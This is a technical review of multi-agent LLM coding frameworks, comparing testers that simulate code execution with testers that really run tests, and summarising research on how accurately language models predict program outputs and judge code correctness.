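Adding a reviewer to a team with only a coder raised the number of programs that were both correct and secure from 60 to 74 out of 119. When the team already had a security advisor, adding a reviewer made no difference, and when it had both an advisor and a planner, the reviewer added only three programs. The advisor had presumably prevented most of the weaknesses the reviewer would have found.

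The reviewer had almost no net effect on functional correctness, adding at most one solved task, though it may have repaired some programs and broken as many others. The original team's tester likewise barely improved results on HumanEval when the prompt contained a function signature and examples.

A likely reason for the difference is that the coder, working alone, had no reminder to consider security, so a security review found new problems. But the coder had already tried to make the program work, and a reviewer built on the same model may well misinterpret the task in the same way. These figures come from a single run with a fairly old model. Yu and colleagues also tested the full team with newer models, and on BaxBench it raised Claude Sonnet 5's combined score from 42.35% to 61.22%, but they didn't measure how much the reviewer contributed.

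Some weaknesses got past the whole team. In a few cases, the code used an encryption function that changes one of its inputs. Nothing in the calling code shows this, so a reviewer would have to know the library or test the function. In others, the program had to verify a digital signature made with one specific algorithm, but the agents accepted a check that allowed any algorithm in the same family. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers should judge whether a safeguard is sufficient, as well as whether it is present.

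## What does the tester actually check in each design?

Designers use the word "tester" for very different procedures, and researchers sometimes mix them up. *AdaCoder* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists Dong and colleagues' original team of analyst, coder and tester among the frameworks that check code against tests supplied with the task. *AgentCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the same tester as a language model that predicts whether the code has bugs. *AgentCoder* is right, because Dong and colleagues had their tester simulate the testing.

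A tester's verdict can rest on any of five things:

1. a model's opinion of the code
2. a model's prediction of particular outputs
3. a smoke test, which only shows whether the program runs without an error
4. a real run of self-written tests
5. a real run of given tests

A small example shows how they differ. Suppose the requirement is to return the second item of a list in descending order, counting repeats, and the coder submits this:

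```python
def second(xs):
    return sorted(set(xs))[-2]
```

`sorted` puts the numbers in ascending order, and `[-2]` takes the second one from the end. The fault is `set`, which removes repeats. For [5, 5, 3], the second number in descending order is 5, but the program reduces the list to 3 and 5 and returns 3. It goes wrong only when the largest number occurs more than once, and deleting `set` would fix it.

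### An opinion of the code

In the original team, the tester gets the program and writes a report. It doesn't have to choose an input or predict the output, so the report may contain nothing that a later run could confirm or refute.

Such a tester catches the fault if the model connects `set` with the words "counting repeats". This is quite plausible, because Dong and colleagues' tester objected to a very similar line in their HumanEval example. But a model could also take the requirement to mean the second-largest distinct value. The program computes that neatly, so the model would approve it.

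### A prediction of particular outputs

A tester makes more specific claims if it picks an input and works out what the program would return. For [5, 5, 3], it would write that `set` leaves 5 and 3, sorting gives [3, 5], and the second item from the end is 3. It would then compare 3 with the correct answer, 5, and report the fault. Anyone can check these steps or run the program to test the prediction.

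The choice of input matters as much as the accuracy of the trace. On [4, 9, 7], the program correctly returns 7, so even a perfect trace would miss the fault.

*CODESIM* (Islam, Ali and Parvez, 2025) uses prediction to check a plan before any code exists. The system, CodeSim, has a planning agent, a coding agent and a debugging agent. The planning agent recalls a similar problem, solves it, and writes a plan for the task. In a separate call, the model applies the plan step by step to a sample input from the task and compares the result with the sample output. If they differ, the model revises the plan. A plan written in English can't be run, so prediction is a reasonable choice at this stage.

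The full example in the CodeSim paper includes a false pass. The task asks for the even digits between two numbers and gives three examples:

| Input | Expected output | What the plan produces |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 8 | [2, 4, 6, 8] | [2, 4, 6, 8] |
| 8, 2 | [2, 4, 6, 8] | [2, 4, 6, 8] |
| 10, 14 | [] | [10, 12, 14] |

The last answer is an empty list because 10, 12 and 14 aren't single digits. The plan doesn't exclude them and collects every even number in the range. The model correctly traced the plan on 2 and 8, an input for which the plan works, so it got the right result and wrote "No Need to Modify Plan". The coding agent then followed the plan, and the fault appeared only when a script ran the program on the sample tests.

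A design can include test cases without running them. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues removed the part of AgentCoder that executes code. They put the function and a set of test cases into the programmer agent's prompt and asked it to judge whether the function needed changes to pass them, so the agent had to predict the test results without running the code.

### A smoke test

ChatDev's tester runs the program after the code review and passes the Python interpreter's error messages to the programmer, who revises the code. The two repeat this as needed. ModuleNotFound errors, NameErrors and ImportErrors made up about three quarters of the errors that Qian and colleagues counted. All three occur when Python can't find or load something the program refers to. They stop a program whatever it is for, and the tester can find them without any expected outputs.

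Qian and colleagues explain that writing test cases for whole programs is often impractical, especially when a program has a complex interface, needs frequent user input or behaves unpredictably. This is a fair point for a game like Gomoku, where the right output depends on the player's moves. But a smoke test can miss placeholder code, such as the empty function in the colour meter. The paper mentions a similar case, in which agents asked for an information management system may use fixed placeholder values instead of connecting to a database.

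The function `second` would usually pass as well. On [5, 5, 3], it finishes normally and returns 3, which a smoke test doesn't compare with anything.

The function would crash on [5, 5], though. `set` leaves a single 5, so there is no second-to-last item and Python raises an IndexError. If the trial run included such a list, the tester would report the error. The programmer might then add a check for short lists and leave `set` in place. That would stop the crash, but the function would still return 3 for [5, 5, 3].

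### A real run of self-written tests

A tester needs an expected output to check whether an output is right, and in some designs the agents' own model supplies it. In MetaGPT, the engineer writes the code, then writes and runs unit tests for it. If a test fails, the engineer compares the error with the requirements document, the design and the code files, fixes the code and tries again, up to three times.

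The engineer's tests can easily repeat a mistake in the code, because the same agent writes both. MetaGPT's QA engineer also sees the code before writing tests. In the colour meter example, one of its tests checks that the colour is initially black, the default in the engineer's code. The other stores white and checks that it gets white back. Both tests could pass even if the program never reads the screen.

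For the function `second`, everything depends on which tests the model writes. Here are three possibilities, with a correct version for comparison:

| Input | Expected output in the test | `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` (faulty) | `sorted(xs)[-2]` (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 9, 7] | 7 | Passes | Passes |
| [5, 5, 3] | 3 | Passes | Fails |
| [5, 5, 3] | 5 | Fails | Passes |

The test on [4, 9, 7] is correct but can't reveal the fault, since the list has no repeats. The test that expects 3 is worse, because the faulty program passes it and the correct one fails. A model that wrongly ignores repeats would write this test. A programmer who sees the failure may then add `set` to the correct program and make it wrong.

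### AgentCoder's separate test designer

Huang and colleagues tried to make self-written tests more independent of the code. AgentCoder has three members, and a run goes like this:

1. The programmer receives the task, including the function's signature, its description and a few examples. It restates the problem, chooses a method, writes an outline in pseudocode and then writes the program.
2. The test designer receives the same task and the unfinished function, but never the programmer's code. It writes basic tests for normal inputs, edge tests for unusual ones such as an empty list, and large-scale tests for speed.
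3. The executor takes the code out of both replies and runs the program on the tests.
4. If every test passes, the executor returns the program to the user. Otherwise, it sends the error messages to the programmer, which revises the program for another run. This continues for up to five rounds.

The programmer and the test designer are language models, while the executor is a plain Python script. In the paper's example, the test designer writes that it will "create and execute" the tests, but it can only write them, and the script runs them and produces the pass or fail result.

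Huang and colleagues give two reasons for separating test writing from coding. Tests written just after the code, in the same conversation, may miss the same cases as the code, and a model that concentrates on writing code may do worse at writing tests. They illustrate the first reason with CodeCoT, an earlier method in which one model writes both. The task is to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer to each other than a given threshold. CodeCoT's program subtracts the numbers without taking the absolute value. According to Huang and colleagues, its tests don't catch the error because they only use lists in which smaller numbers come first.

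The illustration doesn't work, because running CodeCoT's first test would expose the missing absolute value. Without it, the program finds a "close" pair in any ascending list of two or more numbers, but the test expects False for [1.0, 2.0, 3.0] and a threshold of 0.5. Neither CodeCoT's tests nor the AgentCoder tests shown for comparison include a list with a larger number first. Huang and colleagues' measurements are better evidence, since a separate test designer wrote correct tests more often than a single agent doing both jobs.

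Separation also can't prevent two agents from misreading the task in the same way. One of AgentCoder's tests for this task uses [1.0, 2.5, 3.5, 5.0] with a threshold of 1.0 and expects True. The answer should be False, because the closest two numbers are exactly 1.0 apart and the task requires them to be closer than the threshold. The programmer made the same mistake by writing "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so its program passes the faulty test even though the test designer never saw the program.

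If the programmer had read the task correctly, this test would have wrongly reported an error. The executor sends errors only to the programmer, and no step has the test designer reconsider a test, so the programmer would have had to break a correct program to pass.

One of the large-scale tests uses 100,000 evenly spaced numbers and a threshold so small that no pair counts as close. The programmer's solution compares every pair, so it would make about five billion comparisons and take Python several minutes. The script in the paper seems to allow five seconds, so the program would probably fail this test for being slow, although the task didn't ask for speed.

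The edge tests look more likely to catch the bug in `second`. In the example above, AgentCoder included a list of identical numbers. A similar test on [5, 5, 5] would make `second` crash, so the test would fail whatever number the test designer had written as the expected output. A large-scale test on 100,000 different numbers wouldn't catch the bug, because the function handles those correctly.

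It is less clear which tests AgentCoder ran in its MBPP experiments. Islam and colleagues, who couldn't reproduce its HumanEval scores, report that it used all of MBPP's test cases as public ones. If so, its agents could keep repairing a program against the same tests that later graded it, and its MBPP scores aren't comparable with those of systems without access to those tests.

### A real run of given tests

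AdaCoder and CodeSim run only the examples that come with the task, not tests they write themselves. Zhu and colleagues argue that writing test cases is as hard as writing code, and that wrong test cases can lead to wrong programs. Islam and colleagues tried adding self-written tests to CodeSim. They asked ChatGPT twice for five more test cases per task and kept only those that appeared in both replies. The HumanEval score still fell from 86% to 78%.

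In AdaCoder, a language model first writes a program without a plan. A script, the Code Evaluator, checks whether the program compiles, then adds the sample tests and runs it. If anything fails, a second script tries to repair three simple kinds of error:

- It corrects inconsistent indentation.
- If the program ends in an unfinished function, it deletes lines from the end until the rest compiles.
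- If Python reports an unknown name, it looks the name up in a list of common modules and adds the missing import.

Many of the errors that ChatDev's tester reports to a language model are import problems, so fixing some of them with a script seems sensible. The Code Evaluator then runs the tests again. AdaCoder asks a language model for a plan only if the program still fails, and the plan is based on the task and the latest error. The coding agent writes a new program from that plan, and the cycle can repeat up to five times.

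In the paper's example, the task is to find a number's largest prime factor. After the automatic repairs, the program runs without an error but returns 5 instead of 29. It would pass a smoke test, but it fails the sample test.

For `second`, a given test with input [5, 5, 3] and expected output 5 would reveal the fault. The repair script couldn't fix it, since the program already compiles and has no missing imports. AdaCoder's planner would then receive the task description and the error's type and text, but not the program. When a plain `assert` statement fails in Python, the error has no text, so the planner's input might show only that some test had failed.

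CodeSim uses a script to run the program on the sample tests, and submits the program immediately if they all pass. If any fail, the debugging agent receives the task, the plan, the program and the test log. It picks a failing test, predicts what the program does at each step without running it, and uses this trace to decide whether the plan was wrong or the code failed to follow it. The agent then writes a corrected version, and the script runs the tests again.

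The debugging agent's prompt includes the lines "Do not be overconfident that the generated code is correct. It is wrong." This is a sensible way to counter a model's tendency to write down what a correct program would return. The prompt can state outright that the code is wrong because the program has already failed a test, but this would mislead the model if the test were faulty.

With `second`, the log would show that [5, 5, 3] gave the wrong result. The debugging agent would trace the program, notice that `set` drops one of the 5s, and remove the call to `set`. If it instead blamed `[-2]` and changed that to `[-1]`, the function would return the largest number. That would pass the test on [5, 5, 3] by accident, but fail another sample test such as [4, 9, 7] with expected output 7. A mistake in the trace can therefore go undetected only if the resulting program passes all the given tests.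 When CodeSim checks its plan, by contrast, the model's prediction can't be checked by running code until the coding agent has written a program.

For simple tasks, CodeSim allows five plans and five repairs per plan. Counting each plan's first program, it can try up to 30 programs on one task. If none passes, it submits the last one.

Both frameworks can only be as thorough as the examples they receive. HumanEval tasks come with 2.82 examples on average. If none of them repeats the largest number, `second` passes on the first run, and neither framework checks it again. Even an example with repeats may not expose the fault, since the function correctly returns 3 on [5, 3, 3].

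The table compares the designs, with CodeSim's plan check and test run listed separately:

| Design | What is executed | Who supplies the expected output | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original team's tester | Nothing | Nobody, unless the model imagines test cases | The model reported no remaining problem |
| CodeSim's plan check | Nothing | The task | The model's trace of the plan matched a sample output |
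| ChatDev's tester | The program | Nobody | The program ran without an error in that trial |
| MetaGPT's engineer | The program and self-written tests | The agent that wrote the code | The program matches its author's own tests |
| AgentCoder | The program and self-written tests | A separate agent that hasn't seen the code | The program matches another agent's reading of the task on the inputs tried |
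| CodeSim's test run | The program and given tests | The task | The program returns the listed outputs for the given examples |
| AdaCoder | The program and given tests | The task | The program returns the listed outputs for the given examples |

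## How accurately can a language model predict what a program will do?

The original team's tester and CodeSim's plan check reach their verdicts without running any code. When such a tester reports that a program returns 12 for some input, the report's accuracy depends on how well the model predicted the output. Researchers can measure the accuracy of these predictions directly by running the program and comparing the results.

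### CRUXEval's short functions

For *CRUXEval*, Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) had Code Llama 34B, an open model from Meta, write about 102,000 small Python functions using ordinary string, list and dictionary operations. They ran the functions to get the correct outputs and discarded any that needed difficult arithmetic, imported libraries or more than two seconds. They picked 800 of the rest at random, each 3 to 13 lines long. A good programmer should be able to work out any of them in about a minute. One function removes any a's from the end of a string, then any e's from the end of the result. The string "xxxxaaee" ends in e, so the first step removes nothing, the second removes the two e's, and the function returns "xxxxaa". GPT-4 answered "xxxx", as if the function had removed the e's first.

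GPT-4 predicted 63% of the outputs correctly when it had to answer immediately and about 82% when it could write out its reasoning first. Code Llama 34B got 46% even with reasoning. So a GPT-4 tester of that time would have mispredicted roughly one output in five on functions this small, even if it went through the code step by step.

GPT-4 got all ten attempts wrong on 54 functions, even with reasoning. One function takes two inputs, `prefix` and `s`, and removes `s` from the start of `prefix`, the opposite of what the names suggest. GPT-4 removed `prefix` from `s` instead. Gu and colleagues suspect that the variable name misled it.

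A model can get better at writing code without getting better at predicting what code will do. WizardCoder 34B, a further-trained version of Code Llama 34B, scored 73.2% on HumanEval against the original's 53.7%, but it was not significantly better on CRUXEval. The designer of a multi-agent team therefore can't assume that a model that writes code well will also do well as a simulated tester.

CRUXEval is now too easy to be useful for comparing the best models. In *CWM* (2025), a model trained partly on execution traces reached 94.0% on output prediction.

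### Longer runs of real programs

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* followed in October 2026 with a much harder benchmark of 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. Most of the programs are solutions to programming contest problems, and 30 are textbook algorithms. Another 30 cases run a single routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, on different inputs.

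Each case has four questions. Two ask for the final output, once for an input that leads to a short run and once for an input that leads to a longer one. The other two use the longer input and ask for the program's state, the values of certain variables at a given moment, either partway through a loop or just after it. For example, one program reads a string of zeros and ones and updates a few counts after each character:

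| Question | Input | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final output, short run | 00110 | 9 |
| Final output, long run | 01 repeated 501 times | 251502 |
| State inside the loop | The same long input, after 501 characters | ans = 63250, cnt1 = 500, dp1 = 500 |
| State after the loop | The same long input, after all 1,002 characters | ans = 251502, cnt1 = 2, dp1 = 2 |

The researchers tested four models in seven settings, without tools or any way to run code. "High" and "off" are levels of reasoning, and for GPT-5.6 Sol the lowest available level was "minimal". These are the percentages of correct answers:

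| Model and reasoning level | Short run | Long run | Inside the loop | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
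| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The table leaves out 49 requests that got no response, nearly all to GPT-5.6 Sol with minimal reasoning. Counting these as wrong would lower its scores by less than a point. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may do better.

The best model got only half as many short runs right when it answered with minimal reasoning. The original team's instructions encourage the tester to be concise, and a tester that writes a quick report may be closer to the bottom of this table than to the top. High reasoning is slow, though. The researchers allowed up to an hour for each answer, while a computer normally finishes a contest program within seconds.

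The state questions are harder partly because every value has to be right. A model can also sometimes give the final output without following the program, by recognising the algorithm or finding a formula for the result. That is a legitimate way to answer the question, but it would be risky for a tester, because a faulty program doesn't return what its algorithm should.

To see how longer inputs affect accuracy, the researchers compared 2,397 pairs of answers. In each pair, the same model setting predicted the same Python program's output for a shorter and a longer input. The model was right only on the shorter input in 528 pairs and only on the longer one in 147. High-reasoning settings produced 339 of the 528 and 26 of the 147. Most of the 147 therefore came from settings with little or no reasoning, where a correct answer may often have been a guess.

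This comparison doesn't isolate run length as the cause, because a longer input can also take the program through different branches, involve bigger numbers and produce a longer output. In an analysis that accounted for the type of question, the model setting and the source of the programs, neither run length nor the amount of data in memory clearly predicted errors. Programs with more branches and loops in their code weren't consistently harder either.

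Accuracy was lowest on the NetworkX routine, which finds a minimum-cost flow through a network. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning got 6 of 120 questions right and none of the 60 about state. The other six settings produced no correct answers. Answers had to match the real output exactly, but ignoring spaces and line breaks around them would have added only five correct answers across all settings. Results from one routine don't establish how models do on library code in general, but they show that a model can do well on contest programs and still be useless as a simulated tester for other code.

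### Why predictions go wrong

An experiment with much simpler code gives better evidence that length alone makes a run harder to predict. *L0-Reasoning Bench* (Sun, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on artificial Python functions in which every line is trivial, with no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction. The models had to write down each step of the run, and all of them did worse on longer runs. The shortest runs averaged 13 steps and the longest averaged 246. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, got every step right in over 95% of the shortest runs but in 82% of the longest.

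If QwQ-32B was equally likely to make an error at every step, 82% works out to about one error in 1,200 steps. That is a low error rate, but a loop over a thousand items can take several thousand steps, and one wrong value early in the run often makes everything after it wrong.

The model also has to track what each variable contains. *Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) tested GPT-5 on code that only shuffles values among five variables, without arithmetic or branches. GPT-5's accuracy fell as the number of shuffles increased from 8 to 128.

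In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) examined the reasoning behind wrong predictions from four models on 427 programs. The models, o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet, were right about 85% to 98% of the time, depending on the model, the programs and the type of input. Almost half of the errors on valid inputs were miscalculations. Gemini, for example, once calculated 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 and once counted 96 items in a list of 100. When the researchers put the correct result of the failed calculation into the model's reasoning and let it continue, 58% of these errors disappeared. In the rest, the model often made another mistake or didn't use the corrected value properly.

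Other errors came from loops and conditions. Claude treated a loop over `range(-11, 0, -1)` as running eleven times, but Python skips it because the range counts down from −11 and can never reach 0. Sometimes a model made its first mistake when reporting the answer. Gemini, for example, correctly arrived at "aaayyyaba" but reported "aaayyyaab".

Strings are especially hard to predict because models read text in tokens, which often contain several characters, and the same characters can fall into different tokens depending on their neighbours. In Rahmani's tests of a trace-trained model on CRUXEval, strings made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong answers.

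The models in Abdollahi and colleagues' study were also less reliable on edge cases, such as empty strings and the largest allowed numbers. Across all four models, predictions were wrong for 5.9% of ordinary inputs and 10.8% of edge cases. This is a problem for a tester, which should look for faults especially in edge cases.

Library calls add another difficulty, because a single line can start a long calculation whose code isn't in the prompt. One program in the same study computed an MD5 hash, a scrambled fingerprint of a text, and Claude couldn't work it out. The result may also depend on data that the model has never seen. *Themisto* (Grotov and Titov, 2025) asked five models to predict what the next step of a real data analysis would print, and the best score was 19%. Newer models would probably do better, but reasoning can't reveal the contents of a table that isn't in the prompt.

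### Five tests on a correct program

A tester usually checks more than one input, so small error rates add up. Suppose it checks a correct program against five tests with correct expected outputs, by predicting each output and comparing it with the expected one. Any wrong prediction will differ from the expected output and look like a bug, so the tester approves the program only if all five predictions are right. If each prediction is right with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance of approval is p⁵.

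With GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, this gives:

| Accuracy per prediction | All five right | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 93.0% (short runs, high reasoning) | 70% | 30% |
| 77.0% (long runs, high reasoning) | 27% | 73% |
| 46.2% (short runs, minimal reasoning) | 2% | 98% |

A real test run would pass this program every time. With ten tests instead of five, the simulated tester's chance of approving it falls to 48% in the first row and 7% in the second. Extra tests, which would make a real test run more thorough, make this kind of simulated tester more likely to reject correct code.

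The errors are probably not independent. A model that misunderstands one line of a program may get all five outputs wrong. If errors cluster this way, the chance that all five predictions are right is higher than in the table. In the first row it could be anywhere from 70% to 93%, and it would reach 93% if the model always got either all five right or all five wrong.

Predictions are also more accurate for easier programs. On ordinary inputs for HumanEval+ programs, o4-mini was right 97% of the time, which gives an 86% chance of getting five out of five. The tester could also recheck its working whenever a prediction doesn't match the expected output. This should remove some false alarms, but if the program is faulty, the tester might replace a correct prediction with the output the test expects.

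### Why false passes follow a different sum

The function `second` from the previous section should return the second item of a list in descending order, counting repeats, but it drops the repeats. Suppose only one of five tests reveals this. Its input is [5, 5, 3], for which the function returns 3 instead of the expected 5.

To approve `second`, the tester has to get the four harmless tests right and the fifth one wrong in a particular way, by predicting 5. If it predicted 0, it would be wrong about the program but would still reject it. So for n tests, of which m reveal the fault, the chance of a false pass is

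p^(n − m) × q^m

Here p is the chance that the model predicts correctly on a harmless test, and q is the chance that it predicts the expected output on a revealing test, where the program returns something else. The formula again assumes that errors are independent.

With p = 93% and one revealing test out of five, the chance of a false pass is about 75% of q. If wrong predictions were random, q would be tiny, because few of them would happen to be 5. Even if the model were wrong on 7% of revealing tests and predicted 5 each time it was wrong, the chance of a false pass would be only about 5%. If q were 40%, that chance would be 30%. Accuracy on correct programs doesn't show which of these is closer to the truth, because q depends on how the model handles code that is wrong but looks right.

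In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict the outputs of "counterfeits", which are faulty programs written by language models that pass some weak check. For HumanEval, the check was passing at least 10% of an extended set of tests. They gave the models the programs without the task descriptions. On inputs where the fault changed the output, accuracy was much lower than on correct programs. Code Llama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 often predicted what a correct program would have returned, in some cases more often than they predicted the real output. GPT-4 did this less, but still in a sizeable number of cases.

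The models hadn't seen the requirement, so they must have guessed the program's purpose from the code. A tester normally sees the requirement, which could well make q higher.

Later experiments also suggest that models rely on what code appears to do. When Lam (2025), in *CodeCrash*, added misleading text to programs, the accuracy of 17 models fell by over 11 percentage points. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) gave models the written rules of the programming language and asked them to predict whether a program would finish or stop with an error, in effect a simulated smoke test. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers changed those rules, and they concluded that the models still relied heavily on patterns from their training.

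Gu, Li and colleagues also asked models to judge whether whole programs were correct, this time giving them the requirement. Half of the programs were correct and half were counterfeits, so guessing would score 50%. The three weaker models scored about 60% and tended to accept faulty programs. GPT-4 scored about 80% and did not show this tendency.

In one example, the task was to check that every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket after it. The program only compared the numbers of opening and closing brackets, so it would accept "><". GPT-3.5 judged the program correct, yet when asked to write the function itself, it accounted for the closing bracket having to come second.

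Models were no worse at judging their own counterfeits than at judging those of other models. Giving the tester a different model from the coder may therefore not help much unless the tester's model is better. Models were also poor at repairing counterfeits without test results. In most experiments, starting from scratch was more likely to produce a correct program than attempting a repair.

### How often current models misjudge a program

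More recent studies found the opposite problem, too many false alarms. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5, whether short Python programs met their requirements, without running any tests. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six newer models and added programs in Java. Most of the six were small, fast versions, such as Claude Haiku 5.5. In both studies, the model sometimes gave only a verdict and sometimes also had to explain it and propose a fix. The averages, in percent, were:

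| Study and prompt | Correct programs rejected | Faulty programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen, verdict only | 41.9 | 11.5 |
| Jin and Chen, with explanation and fix | 60.7 | 7.9 |
| Farrag, verdict only | 10.6 | 1.0 |
| Farrag, with explanation and fix | 16.0 | 0.8 |

Part of the improvement comes from better models and part from better grading. Farrag found that the original study's script for checking the MBPP programs defined its tests but never called them, so it passed every function that loaded. Farrag removed the programs whose labels proved wrong, but some of the remaining "correct" ones also had faults. After a closer check, the false alarm rates fell to 3.7% when models gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also gave an explanation and fix. For 29 of the 39 programs newly confirmed as faulty, a model that rejected the program had named the actual defect.

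These rates are far better than the 30% from the five-test calculation. The programs are shorter than most of those in the October benchmark, and a verdict doesn't require exact outputs. A model can recognize that a loop adds up the right numbers without calculating the sum. For short functions, a tester that judges whether the code is correct may be more reliable than one that tries to predict every test result.

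The 1% rate of false passes is probably too low an estimate for a programming team. The faulty programs in Farrag's study contained planted bugs, whereas a team's tester has to find mistakes that a model made while trying to write correct code. The closer check also concentrated on programs that at least one model had rejected. If all six models missed a fault in a supposedly correct program, their passes would probably still count as correct.

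Farrag also showed the models what each program actually returned for the examples in its requirement. False alarms fell from 16.0% to 14.4%, and false passes fell by half a percentage point. With the corrected labels, the effect on false alarms was too small to distinguish from zero. The models were already judging these short programs well, and a few examples from the requirement seldom reveal a fault that a careful reader would miss.

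## Do programming teams write better code when the tests are really run?

A tester that doesn't run the code can misjudge it, but this may not make the team's final code much worse. The coder may write most programs correctly anyway, or the tests may catch few bugs even when a script runs them. A clean experiment would change only whether a script runs the tests or a model reads them, keeping the team, model, tests and number of repairs the same. None of the experiments below quite does this, but AgentCoder's comes closest.

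### AgentCoder with parts removed

Huang and colleagues ran AgentCoder on GPT-3.5 with some of its agents missing. Without the executor, the programmer could only read the test designer's tests. Without the test designer, a script ran the few examples that come with each task. The table gives pass@1 in percent, and also the number of HumanEval tasks solved out of 164:

| Version | HumanEval | Tasks solved | HumanEval-ET | MBPP | MBPP-ET |
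|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer alone | 61.0 | 100 | 52.4 | 47.9 | 35.0 |
| Self-written tests, only read | 64.0 | 105 | 54.3 | 62.3 | 45.9 |
| Given tests, run | 64.6 | 106 | 55.5 | 69.3 | 51.4 |
| Self-written tests, run, one round | 74.4 | 122 | 73.2 | 84.1 | 80.3 |
| Self-written tests, run, five rounds | 79.9 | 131 | 77.4 | 89.9 | 89.1 |

Running the self-written tests helped the programmer solve 31 more HumanEval tasks, compared with five more from only reading them. The first round accounted for 22 of those 31 tasks.

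Some of the difference may come from extra attempts. The full team had up to five rounds, and the paper doesn't report how many the partial versions had. If the programmer that only read the tests could revise its code just once, it is fairer to compare it with the full team after one round, which still solved 17 more tasks.

The programmer that only read the tests also had a weak prompt. The example prompt that Huang and colleagues print contains the function and the tests, repeats the usual instructions for writing a program, and adds a reminder to test it. It doesn't ask for the output of any particular test. The model might have caught more faults if the prompt had made it trace each test. The improvement might have been small with GPT-3.5, which often predicts what a correct program would return instead of what the faulty one does. A current model would probably benefit more from reading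 the tests.

Running the given tests helped about as little as reading the self-written ones. The given tests are the few examples in the prompt, which the programmer has already seen, so a wrong program can easily pass them. For instance, AgentCoder's program for the task about close numbers passes both examples even though it mistakenly uses "less than or equal to".

The MBPP column suggests that the versions differed in more than their tests. MBPP's prompts normally include all three grading tests. If they did here, running the given tests would expose every program that was going to fail, and self-written tests could not expose any more. Yet the version with given tests scored 69.3, while the one with self-written tests scored 84.1 after one round. A different number of repairs could explain the gap, but the grading may also be faulty.

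### The MBPP-ET score

The full team's MBPP-ET score is surprisingly high too. The extra tests in MBPP-ET normally lower scores a lot. These are the GPT-3.5 results that Huang and colleagues list:

| Method | MBPP | MBPP-ET | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original analyst, coder and tester | 68.2 | 49.5 | 18.7 |
| One agent writing both code and tests | 79.4 | 59.1 | 20.3 |
| CodeCoT | 89.5 | 63.0 | 26.5 |
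| AgentCoder | 89.9 | 89.1 | 0.8 |

With GPT-4, AgentCoder scored 91.8 on both benchmarks.

Huang and colleagues credit the test designer, whose rigorous tests are supposed to make the code reliable. Better tests should shrink the drop, but it is hard to see how they could almost eliminate it. For example, if a task's short description doesn't say what to return for an empty list, the test designer has to guess what the reference solution returns. The same kind of tests didn't prevent a larger drop on HumanEval, where the GPT-4 team's score fell from 96.3 to 86.0 on the extended version.

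The script in the paper's appendix suggests another possible explanation. In each round it runs the programs twice, once to report a score and once to collect errors for the programmer. Both times it takes the tests from a field called `test_list`, the name MBPP uses for its official tests. If the field still held those tests during the experiments, the programmer was repairing its code against the tests that graded it. This would fit the report by Islam and colleagues that AgentCoder used all of MBPP's tests as public ones.

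Leaking MBPP's three tests wouldn't explain the MBPP-ET score, though, unless the field also contained the added tests when the team worked on MBPP-ET. The printed script may also be simplified, or the researchers may have put the test designer's tests in that field and graded the programs elsewhere. The leak is therefore only a suspicion, but it is a good reason not to rely on AgentCoder's MBPP scores. The HumanEval scores look more plausible, but Islam and colleagues couldn't reproduce them, and the true benefit of running the tests may be smaller than 17 to 26 tasks.

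### A compiler that made no difference

Dong and colleagues found almost no benefit from running code. They added a compiler to their team of analyst, coder and tester, ran each program on the examples in the HumanEval task, and gave the results to the tester to help it write its report. The team solved two more tasks on HumanEval, where its score rose from 63.5 to 64.6, and three fewer on HumanEval-ET, where its score fell from 51.9 to 50.0. Dong and colleagues suggest that the tester could resolve some of the mistakes without the compiler.

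The team worked from the description alone in this experiment, so the examples gave it information that the team without a compiler didn't have. The result deserves some weight because the team with the compiler gained almost nothing despite that advantage.

But the team only ran the examples, and AgentCoder solved just six more tasks by running the same kind. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open coding model, 15 HumanEval tasks and let it repair its program whenever the program failed one visible test. The first program passed the visible test on all 15 tasks, so the model never repaired anything, even though one program failed the hidden tests.

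A language model also had to interpret the compiler's results. As the tester, it still wrote the report and decided when the work was finished, so it could misread a failure or ask for changes to a program that had passed.

A difference of two or three tasks can easily be chance. In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) ran Llama 3.2 3B, a small general-purpose model, on HumanEval five times. The model solved 76.6 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 3.7, and had solved 82 in an earlier single run. Dong and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which should reduce this variation. But adding the compiler's output changes the prompt, and even an irrelevant change to a prompt can change whether a model solves a few of the tasks.

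### Test runs in larger teams

Hong and colleagues compared MetaGPT with and without its engineer's test runs. Running tests raised pass@1 by 4.2 points on HumanEval, or about seven tasks, and by 5.4 points on MBPP. On their larger software projects, the average number of corrections a person had to make fell from 2.25 to 0.83. However, the engineer without test runs also lost its chance to repair the code, so the gains reflect both the test results and the chance to try again.

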